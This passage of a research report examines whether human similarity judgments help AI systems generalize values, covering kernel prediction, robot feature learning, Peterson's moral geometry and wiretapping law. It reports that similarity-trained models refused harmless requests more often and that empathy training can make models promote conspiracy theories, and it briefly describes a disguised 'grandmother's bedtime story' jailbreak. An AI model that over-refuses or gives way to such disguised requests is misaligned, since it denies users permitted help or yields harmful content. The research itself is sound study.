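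However, a system that uses the layout to predict verdicts needs that distance. If sorting is at 0 on a line, opening at 1 and scanning at 2.5, and similarity falls with distance as e^(−d), the formula from the beginning of the report predicts −0.22 for scanning, which leans towards "wrong". Moving scanning to 12.5 changes none of the triplets, but the prediction becomes about −0.00001. Distribution shift is likely to produce separate clusters of this kind. The overall scale causes a similar problem, because doubling every distance changes no triplet but lowers every similarity score. Developers have to set the scale another way, for example by checking which setting best predicts verdicts people have already given.

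Even a perfect layout leaves open which directions matter for value. Add a fourth act to the ward, tearing open an envelope that the patient has said is empty. It breaks the seal but exposes nothing. Suppose people's answers put the four acts at the corners of a square:

| | Contents stay private | Contents exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seal intact | sorting | scanning |
| Seal broken | tearing the empty envelope | opening |

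People's similarity judgments place the acts in a square, but they don't show whether acts get worse from top to bottom, from left to right, or along a diagonal. The verdicts that opening is wrong and sorting is fine are consistent with both top to bottom and left to right, because these acts are at opposite corners. A further verdict that tearing the empty envelope is fine counts against top to bottom and in favour of left to right.

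The triplets do determine the relative lengths of the sides. If people think more about exposure than about the seal when they compare acts, their judgments will produce a rectangle longer in the direction of exposure. This is useful if people notice most what they care about most, but they may not. They might find acts done by machine very different from acts done by hand without thinking the difference matters morally.

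### From similarity to a verdict

Once the developers have a kernel, they can predict a verdict with Gaussian process regression. They could calculate the kernel from distances in an embedding, or build it without one, as in *Kernel functions based on triplet comparisons* (2016). The prediction for a new case is

k*ᵀK⁻¹y

Here y is the list of verdicts on the judged cases, K is the table of similarities among those cases, and k* is the list of similarities between the new case and each judged case. Multiplying y by K⁻¹, the inverse of the table, gives each judged case a weight that accounts for its similarity to the others. The learner then multiplies each weight by the new case's similarity to that judged case and adds up the results.

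For the letter, let opening (A) have the verdict −1 and sorting (B) the verdict +1, with a similarity of 0.2 between them. K then has the rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 1), and K⁻¹y comes to −1.25 for opening and +1.25 for sorting. Someone who compares acts by what the assistant learns might rate scanning as 0.7 similar to opening and 0.3 similar to sorting. The prediction is

0.7 × (−1.25) + 0.3 × 1.25 = −0.5

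and the assistant leaves the letter alone. Someone who compares the physical acts might give 0.3 and 0.7 instead. The prediction is then +0.5, and the assistant scans the letter. Both people accept the same verdicts on opening and sorting, and the algorithm is the same.

The empty envelope shows how a further verdict can help. Suppose two acts in the square have similarity 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they differ on one, and 0.25 if they differ on both. Scanning is then equally similar to opening and sorting, so those two verdicts alone give a prediction of 0. With the verdict that tearing the empty envelope is fine, the calculation becomes

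0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (+1) − 0.25 × (+1) = −0.25

The empty envelope has a negative weight, so judging it "fine" makes scanning look worse. This makes sense because, if breaking a seal is harmless in itself, exposing the contents more likely explains what was wrong with opening the letter. The learner makes this inference without anyone naming either feature, though it relies on a kernel that reflects both.

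Wynn and colleagues argue that errors in the similarities between a new case and the judged cases distort the prediction more than equal errors in the similarities among the judged cases. In the letter example, lowering the similarity of scanning to opening from 0.7 to 0.6 changes the prediction from −0.5 to −0.375, while raising the similarity of opening to sorting from 0.2 to 0.3 changes it only to −0.57. However, their derivation assumes that the new case is equally similar to every judged case. Under that assumption, one verdict of −1 and one of +1 would always give a prediction of 0. The derivation therefore doesn't cover the care assistant's situation, where the prediction depends on which judged case the new one resembles more. The conclusion still holds for small errors in the letter example, as long as the prediction lies between −1 and +1.

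Some tables of similarity ratings cannot serve as a kernel. Gaussian process regression treats the similarity of two cases as the correlation between their verdicts. If scanning has a correlation of 0.9 with both opening and sorting, then opening and sorting must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. People might reasonably rate scanning as 0.9 similar to both, but opening and sorting as only 0.2 similar, because they can compare different features for each pair. Developers would have to alter these ratings before using them as a kernel.

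### Fifty actions and ten values

Wynn and colleagues tested this method with real ratings of 50 actions, including stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, refusing to pay a taxi driver after the ride and wearing a scary costume to a costume party. One group of 200 people rated how similar the actions were, and the researchers recruited another 200 to rate the actions on ten scales, with 20 people for each. The scales covered morality, fairness, honesty, integrity, loyalty and compassion, as well as how enjoyable or difficult an action was and how it would affect someone's popularity or social status.

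Wynn and colleagues then collected similarity scores for the same pairs from 20 language models. They measured each model's representational alignment with people, which *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines as the extent to which the internal representations of two or more systems agree. Their measure was a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the model and the people rank the pairs by similarity in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.40.

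The learning agent used each model's scores as its kernel. It got feedback on 25 actions, then chose among the other 25. In each phase it made 1,000 choices, each from ten available actions, and received a reward close to the average human score for the action it chose. The researchers ran this 100 times for each model.

Of the 1,225 pairs, 625 combine a seen action with an unseen one, and 300 combine two seen actions. Alignment in cross-similarity means alignment on the 625 mixed pairs. The table gives the correlation between each measure of alignment and the average reward on unseen actions.

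| Value | Alignment on all pairs | Seen pairs only | Cross-similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
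| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.48 | −0.06 |

For nine of the ten scales, agents did better with more human-like kernels, and cross-similarity was the best predictor, as the derivation had suggested. This is good evidence that one general set of similarity ratings can help with several values. The participants had rated how similar the actions were without being told in what respect to compare them.

Difficulty was the exception, and Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because what people find difficult varies too much with their own abilities. But in their results, an agent that used the human similarity ratings themselves as its kernel averaged 66 on unseen actions when the reward was difficulty, compared with 43 for a kernel based on description length. The human ratings therefore seem to contain some information about difficulty, which complicates this explanation, even though the language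 models closer to those ratings did no better than the others.

The length kernel, a control, counted two actions as similar if their descriptions had similar numbers of characters. When the reward was morality, the agent with the human kernel earned an average of 71 on unseen actions and made about 18 immoral choices (those scoring below 50) per 1,000. With the length kernel, the agent averaged 52 and made about 438 per 1,000. The researchers also tried the reverse, rewarding agents for choosing long descriptions. While the agents were still getting feedback, the length kernel did better, scoring 80 to the human kernel's 70. On unseen actions it unexpectedly did slightly worse, scoring 44 to the human kernel's 48. In further runs, Wynn and colleagues found that the length kernel's results depended heavily on which actions fell into which half, and that it usually matched or beat the human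 kernel.

A correlation across 20 models does not show that human-like similarity caused the better results, since a model with more human-like similarities may also be better in other ways. But the agents used nothing from the models except the kernels. In a further test, the researchers gradually moved each model's scores towards the human ones, and performance improved for every model. This is strong evidence that the human ratings contained useful information about the unseen actions.

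How much similarity information helps depends on what the learner already knows. The large gains came from simple learners that knew nothing about the actions except how similar they were. When Wynn and colleagues let nine language models choose actions themselves, most averaged fewer than one immoral choice, and alignment was only weakly correlated with reward (0.1). The researchers attribute this to the models' extensive training on human preferences.

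### What the experiment did not test

Before using human ratings, Wynn and colleagues ran more than 2,300 simulations. They gave each action a moral score and treated actions with closer scores as more similar. A "perfectly" aligned agent, which used the similarities calculated from these scores, learned fastest and made the fewest bad choices. When the researchers replaced some scores with random ones and recalculated the similarities, performance fell. Below a certain level of alignment, agents did worse than a baseline that ignored similarity.

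The perfect kernel therefore contained information about the moral scores. If scanning and opening count as highly similar because both have a score of −1, anyone who knows how similar they are can infer the score for scanning from the score for opening. The simulations confirm that the algorithms can use this information and that bad similarity scores are worse than none, but they are not evidence that people's sense of similarity contains such information. Only the experiment with human ratings provides evidence on that question, and its similarity ratings and moral scores came from different surveys.

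The unseen actions in that experiment were also much like the seen ones. Of the 50 descriptions, 23 begin with "Demand" or "Refuse". An agent might learn that it is wrong to demand an A in a class for handing in a single paper, and then have to judge demanding an Oscar for having won a Golden Globe. If such a list is split at random, the seen actions will nearly always include some that closely resemble the unseen ones. To test distribution shift, researchers would have to leave out a whole kind of action, for example by training an agent on demands and refusals and testing it on thefts. An even better test would use a kind of action that did not exist when people gave the ratings.

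Finally, Wynn and colleagues averaged both the similarity ratings and the value scores. They wanted to model an assistant that adapts to one person, but their agents learned average values from average similarity ratings. Averaging can erase the disagreement that matters. If a patient rates scanning as 0.7 similar to opening and 0.3 similar to sorting, and a clerk gives the opposite ratings, both averages are 0.5. The prediction is then 0, although neither person is undecided. With three patients for every clerk, the prediction would be −0.25, so it depends on whom the researchers recruit. *VICE* notes that researchers who pool triplet judgments similarly assume that people in the population share the same mental representations.

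### Robots that learn features from comparisons

In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used similarity judgments to learn which features matter to a person, and left learning the person's preferences about them to a later step. In their example, a home robot brings someone coffee. On some days the person wants the robot to carry the mug low over the table, so that it will survive a fall, and on others high above it. Sometimes the mug should stay away from the laptop, and sometimes close to it. These preferences always concern the same features, such as the distance from the table and from the laptop. Once the robot has learned the features, it only has to learn what the person prefers for each one.

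To find them, the researchers show people three movements of a robot arm and ask which two are most alike. They then train a neural network to place the chosen two close together and the third farther away. If d(1, 2) is the squared distance between the chosen two and d(1, 3) the squared distance from the first to the odd one out, the network tries to reduce

max(d(1, 2) − d(1, 3) + α, 0)

The loss is zero once the odd one out is at least the margin α farther from the first movement than the second movement is. With α = 1, d(1, 2) = 2 and d(1, 3) = 2.5, the loss is 0.5, so training still adjusts the points. The researchers apply the same loss from the second movement's position. After training, they keep the embedding fixed, ask an individual which of two movements they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers.

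Bobu and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people. Each movement of the simulated robot arm consisted of 2,037 numbers, but only four features mattered, including how upright the arm held its cup and how close it came to a person. With 1,000 similarity answers, the method recovered these features and predicted new preferences better than the alternatives. With only 100 answers and no other training, the arm's embedding was no better than a random network. Networks that had learned their features from people's preferences often did worse than random ones. Bobu and colleagues suggest that such networks learn features that happen to match one person's preferences but mislead the robot about another's.

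The simulated people judged similarity by the same four features that determined their preferences, so the design partly guaranteed success. It did so less than the simulation by Wynn and colleagues, however, because the similarity judgments did not reveal whether a person wanted the mug near the laptop or far from it.

In a study of ten people aged 20 to 28, most with a technical background, each participant answered 100 questions about similarity and 100 about preferences. The only features that mattered were the distances from the table and the laptop. The embedding predicted these features about twice as well as a random network and led to better predictions of preferences. It worked almost as well for a person whose similarity answers the researchers had left out, which suggests that one group's answers can be used for other people. The improvement was much smaller than in simulation.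 Some participants judged similarity differently when they viewed the arm from different angles, and some found it hard to weigh one feature against the other.

The researchers had also told participants which two features mattered before asking about similarity. They admit that they had "almost 'engineered'" the participants' internal representation. The study therefore shows that people can use comparisons to convey features that somebody has already put into words. It does not establish whether comparisons can reveal features that people cannot name, which is the more important question for the proposal.

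*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) applies the method to robots that propose a substitute for what a person asked for. With a simulated user, a similarity measure learned from that user's judgments ranked the preferred alternative first 12 times, while a general-purpose embedding and a language model each did so 9 times. The advantage is plausible, but the method had direct access to the simulated user's internal state, which no robot has with a real person.

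### Asking for something else

Later researchers have looked for ways to avoid asking people for similarity comparisons. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025) argue that people who want to customize a robot have little reason to answer many questions about similarity first. They let 25 people choose sounds, videos and head movements for a small household robot, and recorded which options each person tried. They treated two options a person tried as more similar to each other than to an option the person ignored. The resulting features worked better for 42 other people than features a network had learned without human input.

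The method requires no extra effort from people, but its triplets don't mean the same thing as direct similarity judgments. If a person ignores two options and tries a third, the method counts the two ignored options as more similar to each other than either is to the third, even if the person ignored one for being too loud and the other for being too slow. With enough people, these errors may cancel out.

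Other researchers infer similarity from preferences. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) defines a robot's visual representation by which videos in each triplet it places closer together, and counts it as aligned with a person's representation if both place the same videos closer together. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) builds each triplet from a person's preference ranking of three videos. Inferring similarity from preferences is efficient when the robot has a single task, but it gives up the separation between features and preferences that let Bobu and colleagues reuse one embedding for people who wanted opposite things.

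People can also say directly what matters. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a user watches a robot carry coffee and tells it not to spill any on the laptop. A language model then adds the distance from the laptop to the robot's features, broadens it to all electronic devices, and removes features that no longer seem relevant. The method uses demonstrations only afterwards, to learn how much each feature matters. In simulated navigation tasks, a rival method that could only add features got the full reward when adding a feature was enough, but 0.59 of the possible range when the task called for a broader feature.

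When people can name the feature, this seems better than asking them for hundreds of comparisons. But going from the laptop to all electronic devices is itself value generalization. The user may have meant expensive things, or things that belong to someone else, and the sentence about the laptop fits all three categories. The language model picks one based on what it associates with laptops.

The largest recent experiment applies similarity training to language models. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) started from 251,334 judgments of everyday conduct. They recorded each act's moral category, such as harm or betrayal, and a number that combined how good or bad the act was with how widely the annotator expected others to agree. They used these records to calculate how similar two acts were, formed triplets, and trained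 models so that their internal similarities matched the triplets more closely. For comparison, they trained other copies on the same judgments with a standard method that rewards the correct moral verdict over an incorrect one.

The copies trained on similarity became harder to trick. The test used requests for harmful help, many of them disguised, such as one for restricted information in the form of a grandmother's bedtime story. For the smallest model, similarity training cut the share of successful attacks from 26 to 15 percent, whereas standard training on the same judgments raised it by 11 percentage points. Training on shuffled judgments produced only about a fifth of the improvement. Similarity training also made three of the four models refuse harmless requests more often.

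These attacks differ from the training data far more than the unseen actions did in the experiment by Wynn and colleagues, so the result is better evidence that similarity can help under distribution shift. But a disguised request asks for something people already consider wrong, and most would recognize it once they saw through the disguise. The scanner, by contrast, raises a question that people may not have settled. New examples of everyday conduct are closer to that problem. On those examples, the copies with standard training gave the correct verdict 69 to 78 percent of the time, and similarity training improved the models' verdicts only slightly or not at all.

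Li and colleagues calculated every similarity in this experiment from moral judgments, not from people's reports of which acts seemed alike. Two acts with the same category and the same number counted as identical, even if they differed in other ways. To place scanning next to opening, an annotator would first have to judge that scanning is wrong.

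## When a judgment of moral similarity already contains the verdict

Li and colleagues deliberately built moral verdicts into their similarity scores, and people who rate similarity may do the same unintentionally. Suppose a hospital asks its staff whether switching off a dying patient's ventilator is more like giving a lethal injection or more like letting an illness run its course. Someone who thinks switching it off is killing will probably choose the injection, and someone who thinks it is permissible will probably choose the illness. If they reached their verdicts first and chose the comparison to match, their answers give no independent reason to accept those verdicts.

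The circularity objection is that a judgment of moral similarity may already contain the verdict it is meant to support. A nurse may conclude that scanning a letter is wrong because it seems similar to opening one. Or she may find the two similar because she has already decided that scanning is wrong. Or her concern for privacy may lead her to both judgments separately. Her similarity judgment and her verdict agree in all three cases, so their agreement alone does not show which explanation is correct.

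If developers only want to predict what the nurse will say, this does little harm, since a rating that contains her verdict predicts it very well. But if they treat the rating as further evidence that her verdict is right, they are counting one judgment twice. Anyone who can rate a described case can also say directly whether it is wrong, so similarity ratings are worth the effort of collecting only if they contain something that the verdict does not.

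### Reasoning from paradigm cases

Moral philosophers have long relied on comparisons. In casuistry, which has a long history in Catholic moral theology, people settle a hard case by comparing it with paradigm cases, in which there is hardly any doubt about what to do. The method rests on Aristotle's principle that we should treat like cases alike. As Peterson (2017) explains it in *Moralens geometri* ("The geometry of morality"), someone who thinks killing is wrong in one case and right in another should be able to name the morally relevant difference.

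That demand partly protects against circularity, because other people can test the stated difference on further cases. If a doctor says that switching off a ventilator only stops delaying death, a colleague can ask whether switching off a pacemaker does too.

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, keeps the paradigm cases but replaces the stated difference with a number. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, a review of Peterson's book *The Ethics of Technology*, quotes the procedure, which goes roughly like this:

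1. Choose paradigm cases in which there is little or no doubt about what people ought to do and why.
2. For each one, find the moral principle that best explains the verdict.
3. Compare all the cases, including the unsettled ones, for similarity.
4. Place the cases as points in a space, and apply to each case the principle of the nearest paradigm.

Each principle then covers a region around its paradigm, as a property does around its prototype in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. Peterson's five principles for technology require people to weigh costs against benefits, take precautions against uncertain threats, avoid depleting resources, respect people's autonomy, and avoid unfair inequalities. China's censorship of the internet is a paradigm for the autonomy principle. In 2019 Peterson proposed that designers of autonomous systems should represent moral principles as regions of this kind,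 so that they would not have to write down a utility function first.

Researchers can choose each principle's paradigm beforehand, or calculate it afterwards as the average position of the cases to which people apply the principle. Suppose people apply the autonomy principle to cases at (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 3), which puts its paradigm at (1, 1). If the cost–benefit paradigm is at (6, 1), the boundary lies halfway between them, at 3.5 on the first axis, and a case at (3.7, 1) falls under the cost–benefit principle. If people then apply the autonomy principle to a further case at (5, 1), its paradigm moves to (2, 1) and the boundary moves to 4. The case at (3.7, 1) now falls under autonomy, although nobody has reconsidered it.

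The method yields a principle, which still has to be applied to reach a verdict. If scanning falls in the autonomy region, the assistant still has to work out whether scanning reduces the patient's freedom or independence, and two people who agree that a case is about autonomy can still disagree about what to do. In many disputes, though, people disagree mostly about which principle applies. A ward manager who wants to scan letters for smuggled drugs will say that it is a matter of costs and benefits, and the patient will say that it is a matter of autonomy. Shea (2019), in another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, found that in actual cases the need to weigh competing considerations came back in new forms, including disagreement about which paradigm was most similar.

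Every case also has a nearest paradigm, however distant, so the nearest-paradigm rule gives a verdict even on unfamiliar acts. Unless someone adds a limit on distance, nothing indicates that such a verdict is a guess. The Gaussian process prediction, by contrast, shrinks towards zero for unfamiliar acts.

### What the surveys found

Peterson asked 583 of his students to compare ten short cases about technology and say which principle should apply to each. Between 30 and 52 students rated the similarity of each pair on a seven-point scale, typically differing from the average by about one point. Most students (89.5 percent) chose the precautionary principle for the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite several warnings about leaks. In a separate survey, 240 philosophers gave nearly the same similarity ratings as the students.

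Peterson also reports that the students were coherent, because for all but two of the cases, most of them chose the principle whose region contained the case. But he had calculated the paradigms from the students' choices of principle, so the test partly guaranteed its result. If most students apply a principle to only one case, that case is the principle's paradigm and cannot fall in the wrong region.

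The philosophers agreed less about principles. According to Shea, only 41 percent of them applied the sustainability principle to a climate change case that Peterson treats as a paradigm for it. Peterson suggested that this was partly because many of them were American and Americans tend to be sceptical about climate change, which Shea finds unlikely. Whatever the reason, the philosophers seem to have shared the students' view of which cases were alike without agreeing on which principle applied, which is some evidence that similarity ratings are not just restated verdicts.

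A follow-up survey of engineering students at the same university gives a less comfortable picture. Each of 392 students rated all 45 pairs. The average ratings were extremely stable, with a reliability of 0.99, but the ratings of any two students had an average correlation of only 0.29 in one version of the survey and 0.23 in the other. A standard formula explains how both can be true. If the ratings of n people have an average correlation of r with one another, the reliability of their mean is

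nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 173 students and r = 0.29, this comes to 0.99. Averaging the judgments of a group that large gives a stable result even if its members agree only a little. A system that learned from the average would represent the group's judgments reliably but those of most individual members poorly.

The students' choices of principle alone also yielded a map, which counted two cases as alike whenever a student applied the same principle to both. This map closely resembled the one from the similarity ratings. Peterson's supporters can take the resemblance as confirmation that the ratings reflect moral principles, but a critic can equally take it as a sign that the students answered the same question twice.

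The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, in a 2017 review of *The Ethics of Technology*, applies Goodman's complaint to the ratings. She would answer a question about moral similarity by asking "with respect to what?" One person may compare two cases by the risk of catastrophe and another by fairness. In her view, researchers who average their answers are combining different concepts under one label. Lokhorst asks the same question and lists more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, that could be the basis for comparison. He adds that four principles or six would divide the space just as neatly as five.

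Peterson doubts that people can compare cases accurately along dimensions fixed in advance. He would let the researcher identify the dimensions afterwards, from the finished map. The weak correlations between students fit Shrader-Frechette's claim that people compare cases in different respects, but careless answers would also produce weak correlations.

Peterson concedes part of the circularity objection. He says that claims about moral similarity are "of course" a type of value judgment, that anyone who disagrees with his students can make their own comparisons, and that he isn't trying to derive an "ought" from an "is". This means the ratings can't settle a dispute between people who rate differently.

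### Wiretapping

American judges faced a real version of the sealed letter problem when the telephone came into use. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches. The people who wrote it knew about officers who broke into houses to read papers, and about people who overheard public conversations. Tapping a telephone line resembles each of these in one way.

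| What the officer does | Enters a private place | Learns what someone kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into a house and reads the papers | yes | yes |
| Overhears a loud conversation in the street | no | no |
| Taps a telephone line from outside | no | yes |
| Breaks into a house and finds nothing private | yes | no |

In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the US Supreme Court considered whether federal agents had conducted a search when they tapped bootleggers' telephones. Chief Justice William Howard Taft, writing for five of the nine justices, held that they had not. The agents had not entered anyone's house or office, and Taft thought the telephone wires were no more part of those buildings than the highways they ran along. The National Constitution Center summarizes the majority's view as requiring a search to involve a physical examination of someone's person, papers, effects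 or home.

Taft accepted that the amendment covered a sealed letter in the post, because a letter is a paper and an officer has to handle it to open it. Justice Louis Brandeis replied in his dissent that a private telephone call was essentially the same as a sealed letter. He read the amendment as forbidding every unjustifiable intrusion on a person's privacy, "whatever the means employed" (quoted in the Constitutional Law Reporter).

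The Court later sided with him in *Katz v. United States* (1967). FBI agents had attached a recording device to the outside of a public telephone booth and overheard a man passing on gambling information. The two sides argued over whether the booth was a "constitutionally protected area", which comes close to asking whether a booth is like a house. The Court said this argument distracted from the problem, because the amendment "protects people, not places". The amendment could protect what a person tried to keep private even in a place open to the public. The trespass doctrine of *Olmstead*, which made the outcome depend on physical intrusion, was "no longer controlling", in the words of the Court's official summary.

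The justices of 1928 and 1967 could have filled in the table identically. They disagreed about which column, or respect of similarity, counts. Taft and Brandeis would presumably have given very different ratings of how similar tapping a line is to opening a letter. Each man's rating would have depended on what he thought the amendment was for, which was the question before the Court. The published opinions also don't show whether the comparisons persuaded anyone, because the justices vote before one of them writes the opinion, and the writer uses the comparisons to defend a decision already made.

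Comparison with settled cases was still useful because it reduced an open question about a new machine to a choice between two respects in which cases could be similar, and each side could say plainly which one it favoured and why. But the Court had to make that choice on grounds other than the comparison itself.

The law later became harder to fit into Peterson's geometry. According to Teaching American History's *Katz v. US*, the Court said in US v. Jones (2012) that Katz had added the reasonable-expectation-of-privacy test to the trespass test without abolishing it. Either kind of intrusion can therefore make something a search. Suppose the break-in with papers is the paradigm of a search and the overheard conversation is the paradigm of innocent listening. Suppose also that a difference over entry adds a distance of p, and a difference over privacy adds q. The wiretap is then p from the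 break-in with papers and q from the overheard conversation, so it counts as a search only if p is smaller than q. The fruitless break-in is q from the first paradigm and p from the second, so it counts only if q is smaller than p. No choice of weights makes both of them searches. Peterson allows a principle to have several paradigms, and making the wiretap a second paradigm of a search would solve the problem, but it could be added only after a court had decided the wiretap case.

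### Description and setting

The wiretapping justices at least had a full record of the facts. Survey participants see only the facts the researcher chooses to include, so the researcher has already done part of the judging. Peterson's case descriptions were 100 or 200 words long. Shrader-Frechette points out that Peterson's climate case mentioned only facts that bear on sustainability, and that his case about nuclear power in Germany mentioned the triple meltdown after the tsunami in Japan. Most participants chose sustainability for the climate case and precaution for the nuclear case. If the nuclear case had also said that the law limits the industry's liability to a tiny fraction of what an accident can cost, some might have chosen fairness.

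Stuart Armstrong, who works on value generalization in AI, illustrates this with an old story. Plato supposedly defined a human being as a featherless biped, and Diogenes held up a plucked chicken. We side with Diogenes because we know that it is a chicken. In Armstrong's altered version, Diogenes grips a small pale fellow by the neck and argues that he is clearly too stupid to be human. We would probably conclude that the fellow is human, since people can be small, pale or stupid. When Armstrong tried this wording on a recent Claude model, it answered that the fellow was clearly human, noted the resemblance to the story of Plato and Diogenes, and recommended that the objector use a chicken instead.

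Every detail in the second version except the word "fellow" is true of the chicken. The comparison with human beings is reasonable given the description, and the mistake is in what the description leaves out. Armstrong thinks people usually pick out the central features of a situation without noticing, and that a machine needs this skill before its comparisons have any value. Developers who described the scan to raters as passing a sensor over an envelope would likewise leave out the letter.

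The context in which people rate similarity also matters, even when the pictures are the same. Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026), in *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, collected similarity ratings for medical pathology images and for household items, varying the context of the rating task. They then trained computer vision models on the ratings, and the models' performance differed widely between contexts. Daggett and colleagues also warn that performance alone may be a poor measure of how well a model's representation matches people's.

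A later diagnosis can show that one set of similarity ratings for pathology images was more useful than another. Developers have no such test for choosing between two different maps of moral similarity built from ratings collected in two settings. If they choose the map that gives the verdicts they expected, it will reflect their own verdicts as well as the raters'.

### Asking about similarity first

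Defenders of the proposal can reply that people agree about similarity more easily than about verdicts. Taft and Brandeis would have agreed that a wiretap is like a break-in in what the officer learns and unlike it in what he enters. But they would have been agreeing about specific respects, which leaves open how much each one counts. The evidence on overall similarity is mixed. Peterson's philosophers and students produced nearly the same map on average, but individual students in the follow-up survey agreed only weakly. The same students' agreement about principles was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The two measures are not directly comparable, but nothing in them suggests that similarity was easier to agree on.

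Another reply is that researchers can collect the ratings before they ask for any verdict. The follow-up survey did something similar. One group chose principles before rating similarity, and the other group rated similarity first. Both groups produced much the same map, so the pattern did not arise because the list of principles suggested it.

This doesn't show that the ratings were free of verdicts, because people can have a verdict before anyone asks for it. A student who already thinks internet censorship is wrong has that opinion when answering the first question. The survey also asked how similar the cases were "from a moral point of view" and told participants to ignore accidental factual similarities, which comes close to asking them to use their moral opinions. Wynn and colleagues avoided both problems better, since they asked about similarity in general and got the moral scores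 from different people. But their list included acts like stealing from a shopkeeper, and two groups from the same population will already agree about most of the acts on it.

To find out whether verdicts drive similarity ratings, researchers would have to change people's verdicts without changing the act. They could describe the scanner to all participants in the same words, then tell a random half of them that an ethics committee had approved its use and the other half that the committee had condemned it. If the verdicts change and the rated similarity of scanning to opening changes with them, the verdicts are shaping the ratings. If only the verdicts change, the ratings are at least partly independent of them. Peterson's surveys included neither this experiment nor the reverse one, in which half the participants would compare scanning and opening in detail before being asked for a verdict,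 to see whether the comparison changes what they decide.

Researchers would also need to know whether the ratings contain anything beyond the verdict. To find out, they could study people who all agree that scanning is wrong. One patient might rate it as very like opening the letter, because a stranger learns her news. Another might rate it as very like leaving the letter on a hot radiator, because he worries that the machine will damage the paper. If the ratings contain more than the verdict, they should help predict where these two patients disagree. For example, they should predict that only the first patient will object when the assistant reads a letter that has fallen open on the floor.

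The hardest requirement is to find acts on which people have no opinion yet. Researchers could collect similarity ratings when a hospital first announces a new device, then ask the same people for verdicts on its use a year after it arrives. They could try to predict these new verdicts from people's earlier verdicts on familiar acts, first without the similarity ratings and then with them. They could conclude that the ratings added something only if including them made the predictions more accurate.

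## Which similarities current AI systems use

Language models already treat some cases as more alike than others. Training makes a model tend to extend a pattern to some new cases and not others, whether or not anyone has collected human similarity ratings. What human judgments could add therefore depends on how the model generalizes without them.

### Values against style

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatment options, even if that means a longer wait. These doctors all happen to specialize in family medicine. A healthcare assistant could conclude that the patient wants explanations, or that they want family doctors. The two conclusions lead to different advice when the choice is between a cardiologist who explains things and a family doctor who does not.

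The researchers reproduced this situation with invented users. In each test, a language model read 5, 20 or 40 choices that a user had made between two AI agents. The agent the user chose always had the same value and the same surface feature. The researchers then swapped the surface features and asked which agent the user would choose next. One such test could look like this:

| | Avoids harm | Promotes justice |
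|---|---|---|
| Formal language | chosen in every example | option in the test |
| Informal language | option in the test | rejected in every example |

This experiment creates underdetermination under controlled conditions. "The user wants agents that avoid harm" and "the user wants formal language" both fit all the examples but give different answers on the test, just as the two rules about letters give different answers about the scanner. Because the researchers tied the value to the style themselves, they know what the rival hypotheses are and that the examples don't support one over the other.

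The study used 11 values, including keeping promises, justice and tradition, and 20 pairs of surface features that people had rated as shallow and roughly neutral. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta gave 104,725 usable answers. The models chose the option with the user's apparent value 30 percent of the time, while random choice would give 50 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 23 to 40 percent.

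Larger models did slightly worse overall. In three of five comparisons between models of the same family, the smaller model scored higher. The biggest gap was between two versions of Meta's Llama 3, where the smaller scored 37 percent and the larger 24 percent. Extra examples made almost no difference.

Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the rate only to 33 percent. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because their written reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Yet when the researchers named the values, the models matched options to them accurately. Their difficulty seems to be in inferring the value at stake from a series of choices.

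It is less clear that the 30 percent rate is a mistake. Someone who has chosen a formal agent 40 times in a row may well like formal agents, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value-based choice is not always reasonable. To check their materials, they told human participants which value a user preferred, and participants picked the matching option 91 percent of the time. But participants did not have to choose between value and style in that check, so it does not show how people would answer the question the models were given. The benchmark is good evidence of which way these models generalized, but weaker evidence of how far they differed from people. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rate may be quite different for current ones.

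### Similarity inside a model

Training a model on one value can change how it treats other values, sometimes unintentionally. For example, training for empathy can make a model more likely to promote conspiracy theories, according to work cited by Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They looked for a similarity measure that would predict such effects before training.

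They took 66 values from the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. They then trained copies of four openly available models on 49 of these values, one value per copy, using two training methods. Afterwards they tested each copy in scenarios where two values recommended different actions. Let a be how well the original model followed a value, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let a′ be how well the trained copy followed it. The effect of training is:

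(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the model improved, and (a′ − a) / a if it got worse

If training on honesty raised a model's score for fairness from 0.6 to 0.8, the effect would be 0.5, because training closed half the remaining gap to 1. If the score fell to 0.3, the effect would be −0.5.

The best predictor came from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. For each value, the researchers separately averaged the activations for responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it, then subtracted one average from the other. This gives a direction in the model's internal space, called a persona vector. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in nearly the same direction.

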